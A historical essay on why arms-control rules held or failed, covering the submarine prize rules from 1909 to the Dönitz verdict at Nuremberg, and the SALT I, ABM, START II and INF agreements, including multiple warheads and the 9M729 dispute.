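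## The rules on submarine warfare, 1909–1946

The Hague declarations banned gas shells and bombing from balloons, but no treaty banned submarines. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, but the Hague conference voted it down. Many delegates expected submarines to be useful only for defending coasts, mainly for small countries that could not afford large navies. When submarines proved very good at sinking merchant ships, the only rules that covered them had been written for surface warships. Those rules required a submarine to give up concealment, its one real advantage. Germany abandoned the rules in 1917. The naval powers restated them three times between the wars, but Germany, Britain and the United States broke them in the Second World War.

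### What the prize rules required

The prize rules were customary law on how a warship could treat merchant ships in wartime. Ten naval powers set out a version of them in the Declaration of London of 1909, which never came into force, though navies accepted the main points anyway. A captain had to proceed in steps:

1. He ordered the merchant ship to stop.
2. He sent men aboard to check its papers and search its cargo.
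3. If it was an enemy ship, or a neutral one carrying forbidden goods, he could capture it as a "prize" and send it to port with some of his own sailors in charge.
4. If he could not bring it in, he could in some circumstances sink it, but only after putting everyone aboard, and the ship's papers, in a place of safety.

The rules let a navy cut off its enemy's supplies while treating merchant sailors as civilians. A merchant ship lost its protection if it refused to stop or fought back.

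A cruiser could stop and search a merchant ship at little risk because it had armour and heavy guns. A submarine had to surface first and stay surfaced during the search, losing the advantage of surprise and exposing its thin hull to gunfire and ramming. It had few sailors to spare to crew a captured ship and no room for the people it took off. Usually the best it could do was leave them in lifeboats, perhaps hundreds of miles from land.

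Britain made surfacing even more dangerous. In 1913 it began arming merchant ships, and Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, assured Parliament that the guns were for defence against other armed merchantmen. But British instructions to merchant captains (quoted in Scharre and Lamberth) told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile and to fire on a pursuer before it had done anything. The navy also sent out Q-ships, warships disguised as harmless merchantmen. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay 2026) describes how a submarine would come up to inspect what looked like a neutral vessel, which would then hoist the British flag and open fire from hidden guns. By the Second World War, even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship or aircraft.

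### From the war zone to the *Sussex* pledge

German submarines, or U-boats, mostly attacked warships in the first months of the war, and they followed the prize rules the few times they stopped merchant ships. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area as part of its blockade of Germany. Germany answered in February 1915 by declaring a "war zone" around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States, still neutral, proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany was broadly willing, but Britain refused, pointing out that submarines could not follow the rules properly.

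For the next two years American pressure did more than the law to restrain the U-boats. In May 1915 a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans. The United States protested, and protested again after another sinking that August. Germany then ordered its captains not to sink passenger ships without giving warning and providing for the people aboard. It tried a harsher campaign in early 1916, and in March a U-boat torpedoed the *Sussex*, a French passenger steamer. President Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. In May Germany gave the *Sussex* pledge, a promise to follow the prize rules towards all merchant ships, but it reserved the right to reconsider if the United States did not make Britain respect the law too.

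The main penalty for breaking the rule therefore came from a powerful neutral. Britain could not easily retaliate in the same way, because its blockade had already driven most German merchant ships from the oceans, so British submarines had few to sink. Germany also gave up less by holding back while it had few submarines. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* gives an average of 48 in the Atlantic and Mediterranean during 1915 and 58 in 1916. By February 1917 Germany had 111.

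### The Holtzendorff memorandum

On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent the army's commander, Paul von Hindenburg, an unusually detailed estimate of what Germany would gain by breaking the prize rules. Bankers, grain merchants and an economics professor helped prepare it.

Holtzendorff estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including 3 million tons of neutral ships. U-boats had sunk about 400,000 tons in each of the previous two months under the restricted rules. Without restrictions, he expected them to sink 600,000 tons a month and the shock to keep two-fifths of neutral ships away from Britain.

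| Over five months | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 million tons | None counted |
| Total loss to Britain | 4.2 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Share of the shipping supplying Britain | 39% | About 18% |

Breaking the rule was therefore worth an extra 2.2 million tons, and more than half of that depended on fear. The 400,000 tons a month also shows that submarines could operate under the prize rules and do a lot of damage, contrary to the usual claim. Holtzendorff argued that this was too little to win the war, and he thought more guns on merchant ships would make further gains under the rules unlikely.

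He promised that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months, before the harvest of 1917. The North American wheat crop had been poor, so Britain would need more ships to fetch grain from as far away as Australia. He thought the British lacked the discipline and the officials to ration food. He also expected coal production to fall as Scandinavian timber for holding up mine tunnels stopped arriving. He dismissed convoys, groups of merchant ships under escort, as a welcome target for his captains.

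Holtzendorff expected the campaign to bring America into the war but wanted to launch it anyway. He argued that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships, and that American money could not replace ships. He added that Germany could rely on sabotage to keep most of its own merchant ships, stranded in American ports since 1914, out of use during the critical months.

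As for the compliance condition, Germany's leaders expected everyone to know about the unrestricted submarine campaign within hours. They also expected the penalty, but bet that they would win the war before it took effect. Hindenburg said on 8 January 1917 that the army fully expected war with America and that the situation could not get any worse. The Kaiser, his generals and his ministers approved the campaign the next day, to begin on 1 February.

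Germany had other reasons besides the calculation. It was short of food under the British blockade, which the German health office later blamed for 730,000 deaths, and many Germans wanted revenge. The army had run out of better ideas, and the navy needed to justify a surface fleet that had spent most of the war in port. Some officials objected. In a secret memorandum of February 1916, reported by The Spectator (1917), Treasury Secretary Karl Helfferich warned that a new submarine campaign might hurt Germany more than it could hurt England. But Herwig finds that even the critics ended up arguing about the navy's tonnage and wheat figures, which let the admirals set the terms of the debate.

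### Where the estimate failed

The U-boats sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had predicted. Herwig gives an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. The worst month was April 1917, when the Allies and neutrals lost more than 800,000 tons. That month Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that Germany would win unless Britain stopped the losses, and that he could see no way to stop them.

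Britain was nevertheless still fighting on 1 August. Holtzendorff had expected fear to keep 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping from trading with it, but much of that shipping kept sailing. Germany soon had to sign agreements that let the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries continue this trade.

Holtzendorff was just as wrong about food. The government introduced mild rationing, mixed other flours into bread and ordered farmers to plough up grassland. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, so officials only had to give grain priority. The American wheat harvest returned to normal in 1918. The government also postponed house-building and sent the timber to the mines. Holtzendorff's experts had treated the British economy as a precise machine that would break down if it lost a few parts, but people kept finding substitutes.

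Britain began organising convoys in the spring of 1917, over objections from its navy, and they became routine that summer. A group of thirty ships is not much easier to find in an ocean than a single ship, so U-boats met fewer targets, and any that found a convoy had to face its escorts. Herwig counts 393 losses among 95,000 ships that sailed in convoy.

The United States broke off relations within days and declared war on 6 April. The sinkings were the main reason, though Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico also angered Americans. Holtzendorff had correctly predicted a slow start, and only 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of 1917. By the summer of 1918, however, 10,000 were arriving each day, and U-boats did not torpedo a single troopship on its way to France. Eighteen large German liners, the kind of ship that Holtzendorff had expected to be out of use, carried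 nearly half of the soldiers whom the US Navy escorted.

Herwig blames the failure largely on a shortage of boats. A naval study in 1914 had called for at least 222, and in 1917 Germany could keep only about 32 on patrol at once. More boats might have made a difference, but the shortage cannot explain why the forecast was wrong, since the existing boats sank as much shipping as it called for. The forecast wrongly assumed that a given loss of shipping would produce surrender. Germany also made its choice just before the Russian monarchy collapsed in March 1917, which improved Germany's position. The planners could not have known this would happen, but it might have made them less desperate.

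### Writing the same rule three times

At the naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. It offered to scrap its own fleet of 80,000 tons, which it called the largest in the world, if others did the same. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, every other major delegation refused. France argued that submarines protected countries without many battleships, and that Germany's conduct was a reason to condemn Germany rather than the weapon. Italy and Japan also called submarines defensive. The British replied that submarines were mainly useful for destroying merchant ships, and accused France of wanting them for that purpose.

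The United States had supported abolishing submarines at the Paris peace conference three years earlier, but its navy now saw Japan as its most likely enemy and wanted submarines to defend American islands in the Pacific. Captain H. H. Bemis of the navy's submarine section thought abolition impossible, because a treaty was a "scrap of paper" when a nation's survival was at stake. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, observed that submarines would be most valuable against Britain and Japan, island empires that depended heavily on shipping.

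The delegates settled for regulating how submarines were used, and put the rules in the 1922 treaty that also banned gas. That treaty never took effect. It restated the prize rules and required a submarine that could not follow them to let the merchant ship go. It would have punished offenders as if they were pirates, even if they had acted under orders. In another article, the parties recognised that submarines could not in practice attack commerce lawfully, and agreed not to use them for that purpose.

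The London Naval Treaty of 1930 dropped the piracy clause and the separate ban on attacking commerce, and kept only the basic rule. Submarines had to obey the same law as surface ships. They could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in safety, unless it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship. Most of the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so the five signatories confirmed the submarine rule in a separate protocol that November and invited other states to join. Germany accepted it too. It had already given Britain the same promise. In June 1935, the navy minister told Parliament that Germany had agreed never again to resort to unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935).

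Fenrick, in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*, suggests that states kept returning to a rule that had failed because it was a fallback for the surface naval powers, especially Britain, which had been unable to get rid of submarines. Britain could blockade an enemy with surface ships and lost little by the rule. The other states kept their submarines, and the promise required nothing of them in peacetime. The text also left a lot of room for later argument because it did not define "merchant vessel" or "active resistance", and it did not mention war zones, although both sides had declared them in the First World War.

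Some naval officers said openly that the rule would not last. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in 1932 that a submarine on its own could not provide a place of safety in the open sea. In 1935 Lieutenant Hyman Rickover, who later led the development of America's nuclear submarines, argued that navies would have to abandon the rule whatever the treaties said. The Naval Submarine League describes his essay as one of the few public discussions of a problem that senior American officers were studying in private.

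### Six weeks in 1939, a few hours in 1941

When Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the prize rules. That evening a U-boat sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The U-boat's captain apparently mistook the ship for an armed cruiser, but the British concluded that Germany had already returned to unrestricted warfare.

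Over the next few weeks each side gave the other reasons to go further. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report the position of any submarine they saw, and on 1 October announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats where possible. Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships sailing without lights in the English Channel, and on ships that used their radios when stopped. On 17 October, about six weeks after the war began, it extended this to all enemy merchant ships. In January 1940 it began allowing attacks on neutral ships in particular areas. That spring Britain set up its own zone off Scandinavia, where its submarines could sink German ships by day and any ship at night.

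Restraint in submarine warfare broke down much as it did in bombing, but it did not take a lost pilot or an error of judgement. A merchant ship that radioed for help was protecting itself and also calling in aircraft against the submarine. Each side could reasonably accuse the other of turning a civilian ship into a target or a weapon.

At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the US Navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare. According to HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan*, Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, the order reversed a principle of American foreign policy as old as the country.

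The navy presented the order as a reprisal, but it had planned such a campaign before the attack. Fenrick cites the historian Talbott, who traces the decision to earlier choices to build long-range submarines and prepare for economic warfare. Talbott concludes that officers who have a more efficient weapon will use it. Every American submarine carried an instruction booklet that required compliance with the London rule. Theodore Roscoe writes in his semi-official history that the booklet "went overboard" and that the crews set out to sink everything under a Japanese flag.

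This time submarine warfare brought the expected gain. Japan depended on imported oil and other raw materials and was slow to organise convoys, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost. They also left alone the neutral Soviet ships that crossed the American war zone to and from Russia's Pacific coast, which shows that a navy could still tell ships apart when it had a reason to.

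### Dönitz at Nuremberg

Admiral Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's U-boats and later its whole navy. At the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, Allied prosecutors charged him with breaking the 1936 protocol, among other crimes. Their evidence included his Standing Order 154, in which he told captains not to pick up survivors and to think only of their own boat and their next success.

Karl Dönitz's lawyer at Nuremberg, the German naval judge Otto Kranzbühler, argued that British merchant ships that carried guns and had orders to ram and report submarines had become part of the British navy and no longer counted as merchant vessels. He also obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz confirmed that his submarines had waged unrestricted warfare from the first day of the war with Japan. In general, they had not rescued enemy survivors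 if doing so put the submarine at undue additional risk or kept it from its mission. Kranzbühler wanted to show that both navies had understood the law in the same way, and he was careful not to accuse the Americans of a crime.

The judges partly agreed. They acquitted Dönitz over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had violated the protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in the war zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. They did not base any of his sentence on these breaches, citing the British order for the waters off Scandinavia and Nimitz's answers. They sentenced him to ten years in prison for other crimes. Fenrick calls it the only known case in which a war crimes defendant successfully argued that his accusers had done the same.

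The court confirmed that the rule was law but declined to punish anyone for breaking it. The international lawyer D. P. O'Connell concluded that no legal text governed submarine warfare any more and that navies were only paying lip service to the protocol. Fenrick thinks the protocol can still work in smaller wars, where many ships carry ordinary trade, but that in a world war nearly all of a belligerent's cargo ships become part of its war effort and lose their protection. In *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, the US Navy lawyer Harbin argues that keeping an unrealistic rule poses a larger danger by weakening respect for law in general.

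The protocol is still formally in force, but states have largely removed the obligation by reinterpreting it. A Swedish legal database's entry for the *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* lists 53 parties. The US Navy's legal handbook repeats the protocol's requirements but adds a long list of exceptions. One applies when the enemy has made its merchant shipping part of the war effort and following the rule would endanger the submarine or prevent it from completing its mission. That exception would excuse most of what American submarines did in the Pacific.

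### Would a total ban have lasted longer?

Lamberth and Scharre treat submarines as evidence for their view that complete bans hold up better in war. They have a good case. A ban on owning submarines would have avoided every argument about what counted as a merchant ship, resistance or a place of safety. It would also have taken time to break, because a navy without submarines would have needed to build them and train crews. That was slow even for Germany in the First World War, whose shipyards delivered 114 boats about nine months late. Navies in both world wars already had submarines, so abandoning the rules on how to use them required only an order.

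The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have any submarines, and it commissioned none until 1935. In the meantime it maintained its expertise through an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for other navies, so it was ready to build its own as soon as Britain agreed to let it. The ban held down the number of boats, and Germany entered the Second World War with only 57. But it is a poor test of a mutual agreement, because the victors imposed it on a defeated enemy and kept their own submarines.

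The comparison with gas has a deeper problem, because gas had achieved little and each side in Europe could retaliate with it, whereas submarines had nearly defeated Britain and were much more useful to some states than to others. Germany could use them to hurt a stronger navy, which could blockade Germany without submarines. They also gave the United States a way to cut off Japan, an island empire that could do much less to American trade. Fenrick argues that a law of war can work in practice only if it benefits each side roughly equally. If states mainly ban weapons they can do without, bans will look more durable than they are.

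The 1922 proposal to ban all submarine attacks on merchant ships might have been a workable compromise. It was nearly as simple as a ban on gas, and a single sinking would have revealed a breach. But states would still have had submarines ready for use, and by the third year of a war like the First World War, a government in Germany's position would probably have used them. A ban on possession would have been harder to break quickly, but the states that needed to give up their submarines had refused in 1899 and again in 1921.

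## Nuclear missile limits: multiple warheads, missile defence and the INF Treaty

Unlike the rules on gas and submarines, which had to hold during war, the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were made in peacetime and covered weapons that each country could mostly photograph from orbit. New technology strained these agreements too. Both countries obeyed a 1972 limit on missile launchers while putting more warheads on each missile. A treaty limiting missile defences, signed the same year, lasted thirty years, until the United States wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended after the United States accused Russia of secretly building such a missile.

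### How warheads multiplied under SALT I

SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was a five-year agreement that President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. It froze the number of silos, the underground tubes that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but it did not limit bombers or warheads.

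The United States accepted the lower number because it had added no missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States also had more bombers and a new kind of missile.

The new missile carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Its warheads sit on a small final stage that has its own engine and guidance. Time magazine compared this stage to a bus. Above the atmosphere, the bus releases one warhead, changes course slightly and releases the next, so a single missile can hit several targets far apart. Some earlier missiles carried more than one warhead, but could only scatter them around one target.

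Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, list 550 American Minuteman III missiles in July 1975, with up to three warheads each. The other 504 missiles had one each. That makes up to 550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads, on the same 1,054 launchers that had previously carried 1,054.

| | Land-based missiles | Separately aimed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
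| United States, 1975 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Soviet Union, 1973 | 1,251 | 1,251 |
| Soviet Union, 1984 | 1,398 | about 6,000 |

The Soviet figures come from archive documents in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) and leave out the oldest missiles. The 1984 warhead total is the number of missiles of each type times the warheads each carried, added together. Submarines added many more warheads on both sides. The Pentagon's public estimates of all long-range warheads rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 in January 1981 for the United States, and from 2,500 to 7,000 for the Soviet Union. Norris and Cochran, who count differently, put the Soviet peak at 11,540 in 1989.

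MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, called missiles with multiple warheads good killers but poor survivors. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all 1,000 silos takes 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With ten warheads per missile, it takes 200, and the attacker has 800 left. A missile with ten warheads is therefore a better first-strike weapon and a more valuable target.

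### The chance to ban them

Multiple warheads were partly a response to missile defence. In 1966 the Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow, which a missile that released several warheads could overwhelm. President Johnson had approved the American multiple-warhead programme in January 1965, and flight tests began in August 1968.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how close American officials came to proposing a ban on MIRVs, multiple warheads carried by one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency and led its negotiators, urged Nixon to "stop where we are": no new launchers, missile defences or MIRVs. Smith thought each side already had enough missiles to retaliate after any attack. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons out, "you divert the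 arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit its largest missiles with up to eight warheads each, so that 400 of them could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos.

The ban had to come quickly, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests but not the number of warheads on a finished missile. Once a country had tested the system, only on-site inspectors could verify that the country had not deployed it. The United States had conducted seven tests by June 1969 and completed its programme in the summer of 1970.

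In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of multiple warheads, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment, but not testing, without inspections. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so the American offer would have preserved its lead. The Soviet Union still had to test, and its own proposal could have let it catch up. Kieninger argues that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed the American offer to fail, since they knew that Moscow would refuse inspectors. They needed to offer something because Congress was uneasy, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for suspending new deployments.

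Nixon and Kissinger expected MIRVs to restore some of America's lost superiority at low cost. Nixon remembered that America had ten times as many weapons as the Soviets during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles America could keep under SALT I carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, presented the agreement as a way to interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting American ones.

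The US lead in MIRVs did not last, because the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974, and its missiles were larger and could lift more warheads. Kissinger had told a colleague in March 1973 that even equal numbers would mean "a first strike world again". In December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

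Kieninger calls this a mistake, and the officials who warned against it were right about what would follow. It is less clear that Moscow would have agreed to a ban. Nixon never let Smith propose the full freeze, so the Soviet response is unknown, and Kieninger relies mainly on American records. But the United States chose not to ask because it expected an advantage, which lasted only a few years.

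### A threat partly imagined

By the late 1970s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own. With ten warheads on each missile, it could aim two at every American silo. They feared a "window of vulnerability", several years in which Moscow could use this threat to get its way.

Podvig shows from Soviet test records that the fear was exaggerated. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s typically missed by 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners estimated 350 to 400. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened silo falls with the square of the miss distance but rises only with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance helps as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful. Assuming a miss distance of 250 metres when it was really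 400 overstates that ability by a factor of about two and a half. Podvig calculates that even in 1991 Soviet missiles had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

American submarines and bombers would also have survived the attack. Podvig finds that Soviet leaders had chosen multiple warheads in hardened silos mainly to be able to retaliate, but the United States still responded with new missiles, the MX and Trident II. Both countries misjudged the military value of multiple warheads, as governments had misjudged the value of bombing between the wars. Washington first overrated its own advantage and then the Soviet one.

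The Soviets also used a loophole in SALT I. Article II forbade converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two governments had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried six warheads. Many Americans felt cheated, although the text did not forbid the replacement.

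The two countries signed the next agreement, SALT II, in 1979. It closed part of the gap by limiting the number of MIRVed missiles and the number of warheads each type could carry. The Senate never ratified it, but both sides broadly kept to it until President Reagan dropped its limits in 1986.

### Why missile defence was dangerous

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as SALT I, rested on the argument that defending a country's people may make war more likely. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, so the attacker holds back. If the attacker had a defence that can stop 100 warheads, it could stop all the survivors, although the same defence would be almost useless against the full 1,000. Even a poor defence is therefore valuable to the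 side that strikes first. The other side will want more warheads to get through it, as the Americans did when they developed MIRVs.

The treaty banned both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota for a few months before closing the site in 1976.

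The United States had political as well as strategic reasons for the treaty. Its own system, Safeguard, had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke the tie. The *BriefNotes* said that Congress would not pay for all of it, so the treaty stopped the Soviets from building something that the United States could not build either. Strangely, American officials kept the MIRVs after limiting the defences that had justified them. In 1970, deputy defence secretary David Packard had remarked that MIRVs would be easier to defend in Congress if the Soviets kept the system around Moscow.

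### A new reading and an illegal radar

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Some of its designs used lasers or particle beams in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles.

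In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed testing of such weapons. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended this "broad interpretation" by arguing that Article V covered only the technology of 1972, meaning interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. A separate agreed statement called for discussions if either side created defences based on "other physical principles". Sofaer concluded that the two sides could test such defences in space and had to discuss limits only before deploying them.

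Smith and most of the other American negotiators rejected this reading. They said the agreed statement concerned exotic weapons at the permitted sites on land, and that Article V banned space weapons of every kind. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and the Senate's 1972 debates, and reached the same conclusion in 1987. The administration still insisted that its reading was legally right but said it would follow the narrower one in practice. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrower reading, and President Clinton formally abandoned the broad interpretation in 1993.

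This attempt to work around the treaty failed. The new technology created both the incentive for it and the ambiguity it relied on, since the drafters could not describe weapons that did not yet exist. But the lasers were far from ready, so the administration had little to gain by forcing the issue, and Congress could stop it because it controlled the funding.

The Soviet Union breached the ABM Treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites found it under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could also track incoming warheads for interceptors, so it might have been a first step towards a nationwide defence. Large radars take years to build, and the limits on them were meant to give early notice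 of any attempt to build such a defence.

The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. But it faced northeast across Siberia and resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, and the American government declared it a violation. The radar filled a gap in Soviet warning against missiles from submarines in the Pacific. The Soviet Union most likely chose the site to save money, since radars on the remote northeastern coast would have been legal but much more expensive. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

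The Krasnoyarsk case supports both sides of the argument about verification. Satellites found the radar before it was working, and the Soviets eventually gave it up. But they spent six years denying an obvious violation, and the dispute ended only under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and a treaty on long-range missiles. The Soviets also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, but the United States modernised them anyway.

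### The American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his speech and the diplomatic note. Bush said the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", and that the hostility behind it had ended with the Soviet Union. A party could withdraw only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The note cited the spread of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and added that some of the groups seeking such weapons had shown they would use them.

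New technology contributed less than the speech might suggest. By 2001 the Pentagon had destroyed test warheads in space by hitting them with interceptors, which had been impossible in 1972, but the tests were scripted and the system was not ready. The treaty obstructed further testing more than it obstructed any finished weapon. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the administration first sought Russia's approval for the tests it wanted, and gave notice of withdrawal after failing to get it.

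The threat from new adversaries was real, though less imminent than Bush implied. In 1998 North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and a commission under Donald Rumsfeld had warned that a hostile country that decided to build a missile able to reach America could do so within five years. Terrorists were a weaker reason, since no terrorist group had a long-range missile and the attackers of 11 September had used airliners.

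Domestic politics explains the timing of the decision. Republicans had wanted missile defence since Reagan. President Clinton had faced much the same North Korean threat, tried to amend the treaty and, in September 2000, left the decision to his successor. Senator Jesse Helms, whom SpaceWar quoted on the withdrawal, doubted that the treaty had ever served American interests. The attacks of September 2001 then made it hard to oppose policies that the president presented as defence.

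Withdrawal also appeared to carry little risk. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that Russia's security was not threatened. In terms of the compliance condition, American leaders saw less value in continued restraint (a lower R) and expected little harm from an arms race with a poor and apparently friendly Russia (a higher P). A modest gain from missile defence was therefore enough to make leaving worthwhile.

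The gain has indeed been modest. The United States put its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and later had 44 across Alaska and California, enough to defend against a few North Korean missiles but not a Russian attack. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests. Current American plans for interceptors in space go much further.

In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons that could evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a glider that manoeuvres at hypersonic speed. He said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. He had other reasons to build impressive weapons and to blame the Americans for them, but Russian planners also had to consider how US defences might develop beyond the 44 interceptors that existed.

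Its first response, in June 2002, had been to abandon START II.

### START II and the return of multiple warheads

START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, would have undone the mistake of 1970 by banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Submarines could have kept theirs because an attacker could not easily find them. The treaty would also have reduced each country's long-range forces to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads.

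The US Senate approved START II in 1996. Russia's parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and attached conditions. Russia could leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty, and START II would take effect only after the Senate had approved several 1997 agreements, including one on what kinds of missile defence the ABM Treaty allowed. The Senate never voted on those agreements. On 14 June 2002, the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it.

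Missile defence was only part of the reason START II failed. The treaty was unpopular in Russia from the beginning, because much of the Russian force consisted of large land-based missiles with many warheads. To keep up with the United States under the treaty, Russia would have had to build hundreds of expensive single-warhead missiles. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty gave Russia a good reason to leave an agreement that many of its politicians and officers already disliked.

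A weaker agreement replaced it. In May 2002 Bush and Putin had agreed to reduce deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012, without restricting how many each missile could carry. Russia later built new land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States reduced its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each by 2014, but kept the ability to put more back.

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

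The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than the SALT agreements by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, ballistic or cruise, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. These accounted for only a little over 4% of the nuclear warheads held by the superpowers and their allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Arsenals That Will Remain*, but they could hit European capitals within minutes. A ban on the whole class was also easy to check, since finding even one such missile would prove a violation.

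The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, which complicated the dispute over the 9M729, a truck-mounted Russian cruise missile. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and three years later it identified the missile as the 9M729.

Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018. The INF Treaty allowed parties to test an intermediate-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Coats said the tests began in the late 2000s and ended by 2015, and that Russia had since deployed several battalions.

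The United States did not publish the tracking data, which would have revealed how it monitored Russian tests. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on American intelligence and on the judgement of other NATO governments, which endorsed the charge in December 2018. Russia denied the charge, and in January 2019 its officers showed journalists and foreign attachés a launcher and a missile container and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. American officials replied that nobody could measure a missile's range by looking at its container.

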